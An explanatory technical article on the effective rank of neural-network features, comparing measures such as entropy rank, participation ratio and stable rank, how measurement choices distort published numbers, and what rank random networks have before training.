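# Effective rank of neural-network features during training, and how the optimiser affects it

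## What does the rank of a network's features mean?

The effective rank of a neural network's features is a count of the directions the network uses to represent its inputs. A layer with 512 units could spread its representations over 512 independent directions, but trained networks often use far fewer. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) often found only 20 to 100 active directions in layers of that size in networks that had learned to play Atari games. Some researchers take a low effective rank as a sign that training has picked out the few things that matter, others as a sign of damage. It is also unclear how much of the low rank comes from training, since a network with random weights may already use few directions.

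### Layers, weights and features

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers called the weight matrix, and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation*, write a basic deep network, the multilayer perceptron, as

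$$f(x) = W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1 x)))$$

where $x$ is the input, $W_1$ to $W_L$ are the weight matrices of the $L$ layers, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Without $\sigma$ the matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, and a network of fifty layers could compute nothing that one layer could not.

Each output position of a layer is a unit, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. The activations of all the layer's units on one input are that input's features at that layer; "representation", "embedding" and "hidden state" usually mean the same thing. The feature matrix holds these activations for many inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), each row holds the final layer's activations at the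 last token (word or word fragment) of one text.

Unlike a weight matrix, a feature matrix depends on the inputs as well as the network. If a layer processes a thousand photographs of the same cat and then a thousand photographs of different objects, its weights stay the same but its feature matrix changes.

### Rank and singular values

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its rows span. If every row is a multiple of one row, the rank is 1. It can never exceed the number of rows or the number of columns, whichever is smaller. This definition is too strict to be much use on measured data, as a small feature matrix with three inputs and two units shows:

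$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.01 \\ 2 & 1.99 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has exact rank 2, the maximum for two columns. But the two units have almost the same activation on every input, so the three rows, plotted as points in a plane, lie nearly on a straight line.

The singular values of a matrix are its strengths along its principal directions, listed from largest to smallest. For this matrix they are about 5.29 and 0.01. Exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so it counts both equally. Effective rank counts each direction according to its strength, and any sensible version gives a value very close to 1 here. There are several formulas for effective rank, and they sometimes give different results. Feature rank is short for the effective rank of a feature matrix, and weight rank for the effective rank of a weight matrix.

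The weak directions carry usable information, at least in language models. OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, answered 97% of a set of multiple-choice science questions correctly. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions of its features, accuracy fell to 16%. When they deleted those ten and kept everything else, accuracy stayed at 97%. Effective rank measures how evenly the features spread over their directions, which is only an indirect measure of how much usable information they hold.

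### Why feature rank and weight rank come apart

In a linear network, which has no nonlinear function between its layers, the feature matrix is the input matrix multiplied by the weight matrices, so its rank can't exceed the rank of any of them. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) treat the rank of the features as equivalent to the rank of the network in this case, which is right as long as the inputs vary in every direction. They point out that the rank of a nonlinear network as a whole is undefined, so they measure the rank of its features instead.

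With ReLU, the rank of a layer's features can be higher or lower than the rank of its weight matrix. For example, a layer with one input and two units, with weights 1 and −1, has a weight matrix of rank 1 because the matrix has only one column. The input 1 produces the activations (1, 0), because ReLU turns the −1 into zero, and the input −1 produces (0, 1). These two rows are independent, so the feature rank is 2.

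Suppose a layer has two inputs and two ReLU units, and its weight matrix is the identity, which has rank 2. The inputs (1, −1) and (2, −3) are linearly independent, but the layer maps them to (1, 0) and (2, 0), so the feature rank is 1. The second unit is off for both inputs, although its weights are not zero. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect on a larger scale. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights at which a small disturbance hardly raises the error. In a two-layer ReLU network, SAM left many units permanently off, which directly lowered the feature rank.

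A feature matrix can be almost entirely zeros and still have full rank, though. This happens, for example, when each input activates exactly one unit and no two inputs activate the same one.

Much of the theory concerns the rank of weights rather than features. It was already known that in linear networks of depth two, gradient descent with infinitely small steps tends to minimise the rank of the weight matrices. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) prove that this tendency may not hold for ReLU networks, even approximately and even for most datasets of two examples, though it does hold for sufficiently deep ReLU networks in several settings. These results don't establish the rank of the features. Balzano and colleagues list low-rank weights and low-rank activations as separate phenomena. They also say that the mathematical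 theory of how low rank emerges is almost entirely limited to deep linear networks, where the distinction between features and weights disappears.

### What training does

Before training, a network's weights are random. The networks in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), for example, start with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution. The typical size of these random weights is called the initialisation scale. An untrained network still turns inputs into activations, so it has a feature matrix with a rank.

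Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares gradient descent to finding low ground in the dark with a ball: let it roll a little, stop it, let it roll a little again. In symbols, each weight $\theta$ changes by

$$\Delta\theta = -\epsilon\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}$$

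where $J$ is the loss and $\epsilon$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient on all the examples at every step is expensive. Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch, a fresh one each time, which is cheaper and adds some noise. Adam is, roughly, SGD with a separate step size for each weight, which it sets from running averages of that weight's recent gradients. The rule that turns gradients into weight changes is the optimiser. Muon, a more recent one, works on a whole weight matrix at once and gives every direction of the update about equal strength.

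Networks are trained to generalise, which means performing well on examples that were not in the training set. Researchers check this on a separate test set, because a network can fit its training examples by memorising them or by relying on a coincidental pattern. Hanada gives the example of a set of dog pictures that includes several huskies photographed in snow, from which a network may learn that snow means dog.

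Large networks usually have many settings of the weights that fit the training examples perfectly. As Andriushchenko and colleagues note, these settings can have very different features and generalise very differently. The optimiser could therefore affect the rank of the features, because the setting that training reaches depends on the initial weights and how they are updated.

### Two readings of a low rank

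Huh and colleagues interpret low feature rank as a good sign. If the right answer depends on only a few properties of the input, a network that has isolated those properties needs only a few directions to represent them. A network that has memorised its examples one by one will generally, they argue, have features of higher rank on examples outside its training set. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel counts suggest, and a label such as "cat" contains much less information than the picture. On this view, low feature rank indicates that the network has learned a simple rule, and simple rules tend to generalise.

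Huh and colleagues state that the argument works only when the task rank, the rank of the input-output map that the network has to learn, is low. They trained ReLU networks of various depths to reproduce linear maps of rank 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted all of the maps perfectly, but deeper networks did worse as the rank rose, and no optimiser setting they tried fixed this.

On the pessimistic reading, a falling rank means that the network has lost the capacity to tell inputs apart. Kumar and colleagues found this in reinforcement learning, where a network estimates the future reward of each action in each situation. As training went on, the features for different situations became concentrated in fewer and fewer directions, the network became worse at fitting new targets, and play generally deteriorated. They accept that a falling rank usually helps in ordinary supervised learning, where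 the right answers are fixed in advance. They attribute the difference to the targets, which in these reinforcement learning methods come from an earlier copy of the same network. When they used the rewards actually obtained as targets instead, the feature rank did not collapse.

In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) deliberately caused an extreme collapse in feature rank. They weakened the skip connections in small language models, which are the paths that carry each token's representation forward past a layer. The representations of all tokens then came to point in nearly the same direction, and the loss settled at 7.55 to 7.63 nats. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone reaches 7.64, so these networks were making almost no use of the preceding text. Fully or almost fully restoring the skip connections brought the feature rank back, but the loss stayed 0.21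 to 0.56 nats above that of a healthy network. Part of that gap may reflect lost training time. Even so, the return of feature rank is weak evidence that a network has recovered.

The two readings can both be true of one network. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, argue that the feature compression that helps on a fixed task also drives the weights towards states in which units duplicate one another or stop responding. They prove that once the weights are fully in such a state, ordinary gradient descent cannot move them out of it. This does no harm while the task stays the same, but if the task changes, the network can no longer learn the new one as well as a freshly initialised network would.

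Studies of optimisers have associated both low and high feature rank with good performance. In the image classifiers of Andriushchenko and colleagues, SAM lowered the feature rank and reduced the test error. But forcing the features to low rank directly did not improve generalisation, so the low rank may be a by-product of whatever makes SAM work. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead take higher rank as a sign of richer features. In ViT-S, a small image-recognition network, the effective rank of the features, averaged over layers, was 1.86 after training with Adam, 3.39 with SGD and 6.88 with Muon. The Muon features also adapted at least as well as the others to new classification tasks.

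### The question

Is a network's feature rank lower, about the same, or higher after training than at random initialisation? Does the answer change if only the optimiser changes?

The rank of a trained network's features has to be compared with their rank before training to see what training changed. Huh and colleagues sampled thousands of networks with random weights and found that deeper ones have features of lower effective rank before any training, so a low rank in a deep trained network may have little to do with training. In other cases, the rank clearly falls during training. In *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026), the feature rank of a small network was nearly the same at every layer at initialisation, but after 10,000 training steps the features of the last layer were approximately one-dimensional. The rank can also stay about the same. In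 lazy training, the weights move so little that the features stay close to their random starting point, unlike in rich training, where they change substantially.

Two measurements of feature rank are comparable only if they use the same layer and the same inputs. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports that a language model retrained on time series lost only a moderate amount of feature rank on time-series inputs, but on text its feature rank fell from about 165 to about 25. Whether training appears to lower the rank can also depend on when the rank is measured. Li and colleagues followed language models through pretraining, the long first stage of training on raw text, and found that the feature rank collapsed early, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again.

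The cleanest way to test the optimiser's effect is to fix the architecture, data and length of training, and tune the learning rate separately for each optimiser, as Ruan and colleagues did. But their figures for ViT-S compare networks only after training. The feature rank was 6.88 under Muon and 1.86 under Adam, which could mean that Adam lowered the rank and Muon preserved it, that both lowered it by different amounts, or that Muon raised it from a low start. We would need the rank at initialisation to tell which happened.

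## How is effective rank measured?

Del Giudice (2020) describes the effective dimensionality of a set of variables as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance. If a matrix has three equal nonzero singular values and the rest are zero, nearly every measure of effective rank gives 3. In real feature matrices the singular values are unequal, and the measures differ in how much weight they give the small ones.

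All of these measures need only the singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_Q$, where $Q$ is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The running example is a matrix with one singular value of 10 and nine of 1, so its exact rank is 10.

Some formulas use the squares of the singular values. If the researcher first subtracts each unit's average activation from its column, a squared singular value divided by the number of inputs is the variance of the features along the corresponding direction. These variances are the eigenvalues, usually written $\lambda$, of the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of units varies together. A formula written in terms of $\lambda$ therefore uses squared singular values. Squaring gives the strongest directions much more weight. In the example, the strongest direction has 53% of the sum of the singular values (10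 out of 19) but 92% of the sum of their squares (100 out of 109).

### Entropy rank

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed the measure for signal processing. They wanted to find the settings at which a matrix loses rank, and exact rank is no help to a numerical optimiser because it jumps from one whole number to the next. Their version varies smoothly. It turns each singular value into a share of the total and takes the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

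$$\mathrm{erank}(A) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{Q} p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The entropy (the sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign) measures how evenly the total is spread across directions. It is 0 if one direction has the whole total and $\ln k$ if $k$ directions have equal shares, so the exponential converts it back into a number of directions. The example has an entropy of 1.73 and an entropy rank of about 5.65.

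Roy and Vetterli prove that the entropy rank always lies between 1 and the exact rank, and that it doesn't change if the whole matrix is multiplied by a constant or rotated. Their example is a matrix of correlations among four variables arranged in a ring, where neighbours have correlation $\rho$ and opposite variables $\rho^2$. The exact rank is 4 for every $\rho$ strictly between −1 and 1, but the entropy rank falls from 4 when $\rho$ is 0 to about 3.1 when it is 0.5 and about 1.5 when it is 0.9.

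Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, applied the formula to the features of image networks trained without labels, as a way of predicting how useful those features would be:

$$\mathrm{RankMe}(Z) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k(Z)}{\sum_j \sigma_j(Z)} + \epsilon$$

Here $Z$ is the feature matrix and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. RankMe is otherwise identical to Roy and Vetterli's effective rank.

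Many later papers compute the entropy from the squared singular values instead, with $p_k = \sigma_k^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$. For the example this gives 1.59 instead of 5.65. Roy and Vetterli interpret their measure as the average number of significant dimensions, using random vectors whose variance along the $k$-th direction is $\sigma_k$. In a feature matrix the variance along the $k$-th direction is proportional to $\sigma_k^2$, so their interpretation fits the squared version. The unsquared version gives more weight to weak directions, which can be an advantage because weak directions can carry usable information, as they did in OLMo-2 7B.

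### Participation ratio and stable rank

The participation ratio is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of the squared variances:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

It came into the study of neural networks from physics and neuroscience. Its reciprocal is a standard way for physicists to tell whether a quantum state spreads over a whole material or sits on a few atoms, according to *Differential Functionalism* (2026), which uses "effective rank" to mean the participation ratio. The same paper rewrites the formula in terms of the exact rank $r$ and the mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ of the nonzero squared singular values:

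$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{r}{1 + s^2/\mu^2}$$

So the participation ratio is the exact rank, reduced according to how uneven the spectrum is. In the example, $r$ is 10 and $s^2/\mu^2$ is about 7.4, so the participation ratio is $10/(1 + 7.4) \approx 1.19$.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a very weak extra direction raises the exact rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio. It also cites a neuroscience finding that if the participation ratio is $n$, the $n$ strongest directions typically account for 70–80% of the variance. With a participation ratio of 20, the directions beyond the strongest 20 would therefore typically still hold 20–30% of the variance.

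Stable rank compares the total with the strongest direction alone:

$$\mathrm{srank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

In the example this is 109/100, or 1.09. Stable rank takes little compute to approximate because it doesn't require the full list of singular values. But it depends so heavily on the strongest direction that it can fail to reflect the others. When Huh and colleagues compared several measures on the weights of linear networks, stable rank was often close to 1 and gave them little information.

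The name "stable rank" is also a little misleading. Stable rank changes only slightly when the matrix changes slightly, but *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) shows that it has none of the fundamental properties of exact rank. For instance, removing part of a matrix can never raise its exact rank but can raise its stable rank. If the example's ten directions correspond to ten separate units, deleting the unit with strength 10 raises the stable rank from 1.09 to 9. Pruning a layer or leaving out a few unusual inputs can therefore make the layer's features appear richer.

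For this reason, some researchers report both stable rank and an entropy rank. In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) use stable rank to detect a single dominant direction and the entropy rank on singular values to check whether other directions remain. They count a network as destructively collapsed only if its stable rank has fallen to 1.05 or less and stayed there at the end of training, and its final entropy rank is at most 1.5. Both measures are needed because, if the example's first singular value is changed from 10 to 20, the stable rank of 1.02 suggests complete collapse, but the entropy rank is still 3.7.

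### One family of measures

Several of these measures are special cases of one formula. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, use it to study how optimisers affect language models. With $p_i$ as the share of the variance in direction $i$, the Rényi effective rank of order $\alpha$ is

$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

A larger order $\alpha$ gives more weight to the strong directions. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the exact rank. At $\alpha = 1$ it divides by zero, but its limit is the entropy rank computed from squared singular values, which Jha and Reagen call soft rank. At $\alpha = 2$ it gives the participation ratio, which they call hard rank. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it approaches $1/p_1$, the stable rank.

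For the example, $R_0$ is 10, $R_{0.5}$ is 3.31, $R_1$ is 1.59, $R_2$ is 1.19 and the limit as $\alpha \to \infty$ is 1.09. For any matrix, the values never rise as $\alpha$ increases, so if a paper reports a participation ratio higher than the entropy rank on squares for the same features, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

Jha and Reagen measure the gap between the two ranks as $\log R_1 - \log R_2$, which is zero when all the nonzero variances are equal and about 0.3 in the example. A large gap means that one or a few directions have much higher variance than a long tail of weak ones. The two ranks can also grow at different rates as a layer gets wider, so using only one can give an incomplete picture.

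The entropy rank on plain singular values belongs to the same $R_\alpha$ family, but it uses $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j \sigma_j$ instead of $p_i$ computed from these variances.

### Thresholded rank

A more direct approach is to choose a cut-off and count the directions that pass it. The reinforcement learning results in the previous section used a version of this. Kumar and colleagues count the fewest directions that together account for 99% of the sum of the singular values:

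$$\mathrm{srank}_\delta(\Phi) = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i(\Phi)}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i(\Phi)} \ge 1-\delta\Big\}, \qquad \delta = 0.01$$

$\Phi$ is the feature matrix of the layer before the output. The thresholded rank is different from the stable rank, despite its symbol. In the example, the first nine directions account for 18/19, or about 95%, of the sum of the singular values. This is below the threshold, so the thresholded rank is 10. If the rule instead required 90% of the sum of squared singular values, the first direction would be enough and the rank would be 1.

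The 99% rule can also count a lot of noise. Suppose that a layer of 512 units has ten directions with singular value 1 and 502 with singular value 0.001. The weak directions together make up almost 5% of the sum, so the 99% rule has to include most of them and gives a rank of 407. The entropy rank on singular values is 14.6, and the entropy rank on squares and the participation ratio are both 10.0. A low thresholded rank, like those that Kumar and colleagues found, is therefore fairly strong evidence that the remaining directions are very weak, but a high one may come mostly from negligible directions.

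Other papers set the cut-off differently. Garrido and colleagues describe a standard numerical rule that counts a singular value if it exceeds $\sigma_1$ times the larger dimension of the matrix times about $10^{-7}$. For a matrix with 25,600 rows, the cut-off is about 0.26% of $\sigma_1$. Huh and colleagues instead count each singular value that makes up at least a fixed share of the sum, and they found that changing the share from 0.001 to 0.01 changed the measured rank drastically. Their rule can also fail in wide layers. With the cut-off at 0.01, a matrix with 512 equal singular values has a thresholded rank of zero, because each is only 0.2% of the sum. Their own experiments with this rule used narrower matrices, where this problem doesn't arise.

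### The power-law exponent

A different kind of summary describes how fast the variances fall off. Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, found that in many trained image networks the variances roughly follow a power law:

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

Researchers plot the variances on logarithmic axes against their position in the list and fit a straight line. The slope gives the exponent $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the Rényi order, also written $\alpha$. A small exponent means the variances decline slowly and many directions are in use, while a large exponent means a few directions dominate.

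Li and colleagues track the exponent alongside an entropy rank because the exponent, unlike the rank, doesn't depend on the number of units. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, the participation ratio is about 16 for a layer of 100 units and about 34 for a layer of 1,000 units. The exponent is therefore convenient for comparing the shape of the spectrum in models of different widths, but it doesn't measure how many directions a model uses.

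It also assumes that the variances follow a power law. Garrido and colleagues found that this assumption fails when the features have collapsed, which is when a rank measure is most needed. The running example is a simple case, where a least-squares fit gives an exponent of about 1.4 but predicts a largest variance of 14 instead of the actual 100.

### How the measures disagree

The table compares the example with a second matrix that has three equal singular values and no others.

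| Measure | One of 10, nine of 1 | Three equal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 10 | 3 |
| Thresholded rank (99% of the sum) | 10 | 3 |
| Entropy rank on singular values | 5.65 | 3 |
| Entropy rank on squares | 1.59 | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 1.19 | 3 |
| Stable rank | 1.09 | 3 |

The first matrix has the higher rank by the top three measures, and the second by the bottom three. If the matrices were features from the same network trained with two optimisers, a researcher could truthfully report that either optimiser produced the higher rank, depending on the measure used.

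Even when both are computed from squared singular values, entropy rank and participation ratio can order layers differently. Suppose one layer has half of its variance in a single direction and 1% in each of fifty others, while a second layer spreads its variance equally over five directions. The entropy rank is 14.1 for the first layer and 5 for the second, but the participation ratio is 3.9 for the first and 5 for the second. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which uses both measures on text embeddings, notes that they often agree qualitatively but can diverge when the spectrum has a heavy tail.

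Measures of effective rank disagree less often among similar networks. Garrido and colleagues compared RankMe with a thresholded rank across their networks and found a correlation of 0.99. But when they gave the networks images from a new dataset, RankMe fell by around 50% in some cases, while the thresholded rank stayed almost the same. They suggest this is probably because some features are rarer in the new images. The corresponding directions become weaker, which lowers RankMe because it is based on entropy, but they remain above the threshold.

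### Why published numbers are hard to compare

Two papers can use the same formula and still get incompatible numbers, because the formula is applied to different matrices.

Centring subtracts each unit's average activation, which removes the part of the features that is the same for every input. Without centring, that shared part counts as a direction, often by far the strongest. Suppose the features vary equally in ten directions, with variance 1 in each, and share an average vector of length 10 that points in an eleventh direction. The participation ratio is 10 with centring and 1.21 without it. Skipping centring distorts stable rank in the same way. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* finds lower values without centring for this reason, though its main comparisons come out the same with or without it.

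Chun and colleagues also distinguish between centring each column, which removes each unit's average over the inputs, and centring each row, which removes each input's average over the units. The two generally give different ranks. Li and colleagues centre the columns, as do Jha and Reagen. RankMe, as Garrido and colleagues define it, uses the raw singular values.

**Cosine similarity.** Huh and colleagues compute the rank from a Gram matrix, which has one row and one column per input and records how similar the features of each pair of inputs are. Its singular values are the squares of the feature matrix's, so an entropy rank computed from the Gram matrix uses the squared singular values of the feature matrix.

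Huh and colleagues measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, which rescales every input's features to length 1. This stops a few inputs with large activations from dominating the result. For example, if two inputs have the features (100, 0) and (0, 1), the participation ratio is almost exactly 1 for the raw features and exactly 2 after rescaling. Huh and colleagues saw the same trend with depth when they used other similarity measures, but their numerical results depend on using the cosine.

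Huh and colleagues also leave out the exponential, "for convenience", and report the entropy itself, so a value of 2.0 in their paper means about 7.4 directions. The axis of one of their plots runs from 1.4 to 2.2, or about 4 to 9 directions, and a drop of 0.7 on it means that the number of directions has halved. The difference is easy to miss. In the running example, the entropy of the singular values is 1.73 and the entropy rank of their squares is 1.59, but the 1.73 corresponds to 5.65 directions.

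**The number of inputs.** Gowda and Mittal's synthetic experiments use 32 training inputs and layers with a base width of 256 units, so no measure can go above 32 there. The bias persists well beyond this hard limit. Chun and colleagues show that if $P$ inputs and $Q$ units are sampled from a much larger population whose true participation ratio is $\gamma$, the measured value is roughly given by

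$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The approximation assumes centred data, inputs and units of uniform strength, and large values of $P$, $Q$ and $\gamma$. Researchers can usually record every unit in a layer of an artificial network, so only the sampling of inputs matters and the $1/Q$ term drops out. If a layer's true participation ratio were 100, the measured value would then be about 33 with 50 inputs, 83 with 500 and 99 with 15,000.

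Measuring effective rank on too few inputs can make the effect of training look smaller than it is. With 100 inputs, a tenfold drop in the true value from 1,000 to 100 would appear as a drop from about 91 to 50.

Chun and colleagues offer a correction for the participation ratio, which can be written as one average of products of activations divided by another. The bias comes mainly from terms in which an input or a unit is paired with itself, so their estimator leaves those terms out. In simulations with a true value of 50, it stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of $P$ and $Q$. They also tested it on the language model Llama 3, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary formula gave much too low a rank at every layer but preserved the overall pattern across layers. The same correction can't be used for entropy rank, which can't be written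 as a ratio of such averages. The usual check for entropy rank is to add inputs until the value stops changing. Garrido and colleagues found that 10,000 images gave more than 95% of the final value for layers with 2,048 outputs, and they used 25,600.

Studies differ in which layer they measure. Huh and colleagues measure the features just before the output, as do Li and colleagues in language models. Jha and Reagen measure features inside a language model's feed-forward blocks, which expand the features into a wider layer, apply a nonlinear function and compress them again. They measure both before and after the nonlinear function. For their synthetic networks, Gowda and Mittal mainly report the lowest rank found in any layer, which is a good way to find a bottleneck but is never higher than the rank of the layer before the output.

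The choice of layer can matter a lot even within one network. In Llama 3, Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio rises towards the middle layers and then falls. Garrido and colleagues measure rank at the output of the projector, a few extra layers that exist only during training, but the features people use afterwards come from an earlier layer. Their RankMe values therefore don't measure the rank of the features whose usefulness they predict. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) applies the entropy rank to weight matrices instead of feature matrices and averages the results, weighted by parameter count. This gives a weight rank with the same name as the feature rank.

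Studies measure rank on different inputs. Kumar and colleagues use a batch of the training data, Huh and colleagues use the test set, and Gowda and Mittal use training inputs without augmentation (the random cropping and flipping that many image networks see during training). Agrawal and colleagues found no significant difference between the power-law exponents on training and test sets. But their networks had been trained on another dataset, ImageNet, and not fitted to either set, so the result doesn't settle whether a network has the same feature rank on examples it has fitted as on new ones.

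The measured rank also depends on the mix of inputs. In language, a few common tokens make up most of any text and can dominate the spectrum. Jha and Reagen therefore split tokens into common, medium and rare groups, each making up about a third of all occurrences, and compute a separate rank for each group.

"Effective rank" may mean the entropy rank on singular values, the entropy itself or the participation ratio. The name RankMe is also ambiguous, because Li and colleagues use it for an entropy rank on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which is the version that uses squared singular values. On the running example, Garrido and colleagues' RankMe is 5.65 and Li and colleagues' is 1.59.

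### What a report of feature rank should state

Readers can interpret a feature rank only if the paper gives the formula, including whether it uses singular values or their squares and whether it takes the exponential of the entropy. The paper should also say which layer the features come from, whether they were measured before or after the nonlinear function and, for a language model, at which tokens. It should report how many inputs were used, whether the network had trained on them, and whether the features were centred or rescaled.

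The paper should also give the rank at step 0 on the same inputs. Gowda and Mittal start recording at the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Most of the networks they class as destructively collapsed already had a stable rank of 1.05 or less by then, so their records can't show whether the rank was that low from the start or fell during the first epoch.

A complete statement, with invented numbers, might read: "The entropy rank (the exponential of the entropy of the normalised squared singular values) of the centred last-layer features at the last token of 15,000 held-out texts was 210 at initialisation and 140 after training." Publishing the singular values themselves would be better still, since anyone could then calculate every measure in this section.

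## What rank do features have before training?

An untrained network's weight matrices have high rank, but the features they produce can have low rank. A square matrix of independent, normally distributed numbers almost surely has full exact rank, and its singular values are fairly even. For a large matrix, the entropy rank on singular values is about 80% of the width, the participation ratio 50% and the stable rank 25%. A 512-unit layer therefore starts with a weight rank of about 412, 256 or 128 by these three measures.

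The feature rank can start far below this because the singular values of a product of random matrices become more uneven as more matrices are multiplied, and because ReLU gives the features of all inputs a large shared component.

### Depth

A random matrix stretches some directions more than others. In a linear network, the next layer's matrix is independent of the first, so it has no tendency to undo the imbalance. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2020) cites a classical result on products of independent random matrices: the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest grows exponentially with the number of matrices. At any fixed width, the product therefore approaches rank 1 as layers are added. For normally distributed weights and a width of 32, the ratio grows by a little under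 2% per layer in the long run, so collapse to a single direction takes hundreds of layers. The rank falls a long way before that because the directions weaker than the second shrink even faster.

Huh and colleagues used 4,096 random draws of the weights to estimate how feature rank is distributed in networks of depth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Every layer, including the input and output, had 32 units, and each network processed 256 random inputs. The distribution moved towards lower rank with each increase in depth, and the distributions for different depths overlapped only slightly. This happened in linear and ReLU networks, with normally and uniformly distributed weights. Their plots cover entropies from 1.0 to 2.2, which means about 2.7 to 9 directions out of a possible 32.

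The lower rank is more surprising in linear networks. Extra linear layers don't change what a network can compute, so the lower rank comes only from how products of random matrices are distributed.

Huh and colleagues also prove a theorem about this case. In a linear network whose weights all come independently from the same normal distribution, the entropy rank of the product $W_L \cdots W_1$ falls as $L$ increases, in the limit of infinite width. The proof uses a known formula for the singular values of a product of large square Gaussian matrices. It treats $L$ as a continuous variable and argues that the derivative of the entropy with respect to $L$ is negative, though it doesn't print the final integral. The same distribution gives simple expressions for two other measures at width $d$:

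$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{d}{L+1}, \qquad \mathrm{srank} = d\,\frac{L^L}{(L+1)^{L+1}} \approx \frac{d}{eL} \text{ for large } L$$

Working out the entropy rank from this distribution as well gives the following values, as shares of the width:

| Matrices multiplied | Entropy rank on singular values | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 15% |
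| 4 | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| 8 | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 16 | 19% | 6% | 2% |

Each of the 16 matrices in the last row still has the rank shown in the first row. Only their product has low rank.

The theorem assumes square matrices, normally distributed weights, infinite width and no nonlinear function. The infinite width seems to matter least, since Huh and colleagues found that matrices of width 32 and 256 already have singular values close to the predicted ones. The theorem is also about weights, not features, but when they passed images of handwritten digits through random linear networks of one to eight layers, the rank of the features rose and fell almost one for one with the rank of the product. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, so the evidence for them is the sampling experiment.

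### The mean that ReLU adds

A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, so its average is above zero unless the unit is always off. This is enough to produce a dominant direction in an uncentred feature matrix.

Suppose that a unit's pre-activation, the number that goes into ReLU, is a standard normal variable $g$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(g)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(g)^2] = \frac{1}{2}$$

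In a layer of $d$ such units, the average feature vector has 0.399 in every position, so its squared length is $d/(2\pi)$. The squared length of an individual input's feature vector, often called its energy, is $d/2$ on average. The mean direction therefore carries a share of

$$\frac{d/(2\pi)}{d/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 32\%$$

of the energy. Stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy in the strongest direction, and the strongest direction has at least this share. With plenty of inputs, the stable rank is thus at most about $\pi \approx 3.14$, whether the layer has a hundred units or a million.

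The other 68% of the energy is not concentrated at all. If the pre-activations are independent, each unit varies around its average with variance $1/2 - 1/(2\pi) \approx 0.341$, and no direction is stronger than another. Subtracting the averages leaves a matrix of full rank by every measure. For 512 units and unlimited inputs, the values are:

| Measure | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy rank on singular values | 486 | 512 |
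| Entropy rank on squares | 130 | 512 |
| Participation ratio | 9.7 | 512 |
| Stable rank | 3.1 | 512 |

The features of an untrained ReLU layer appear nearly collapsed when measured by uncentred stable rank, but nearly full rank when measured by the entropy rank of their singular values.

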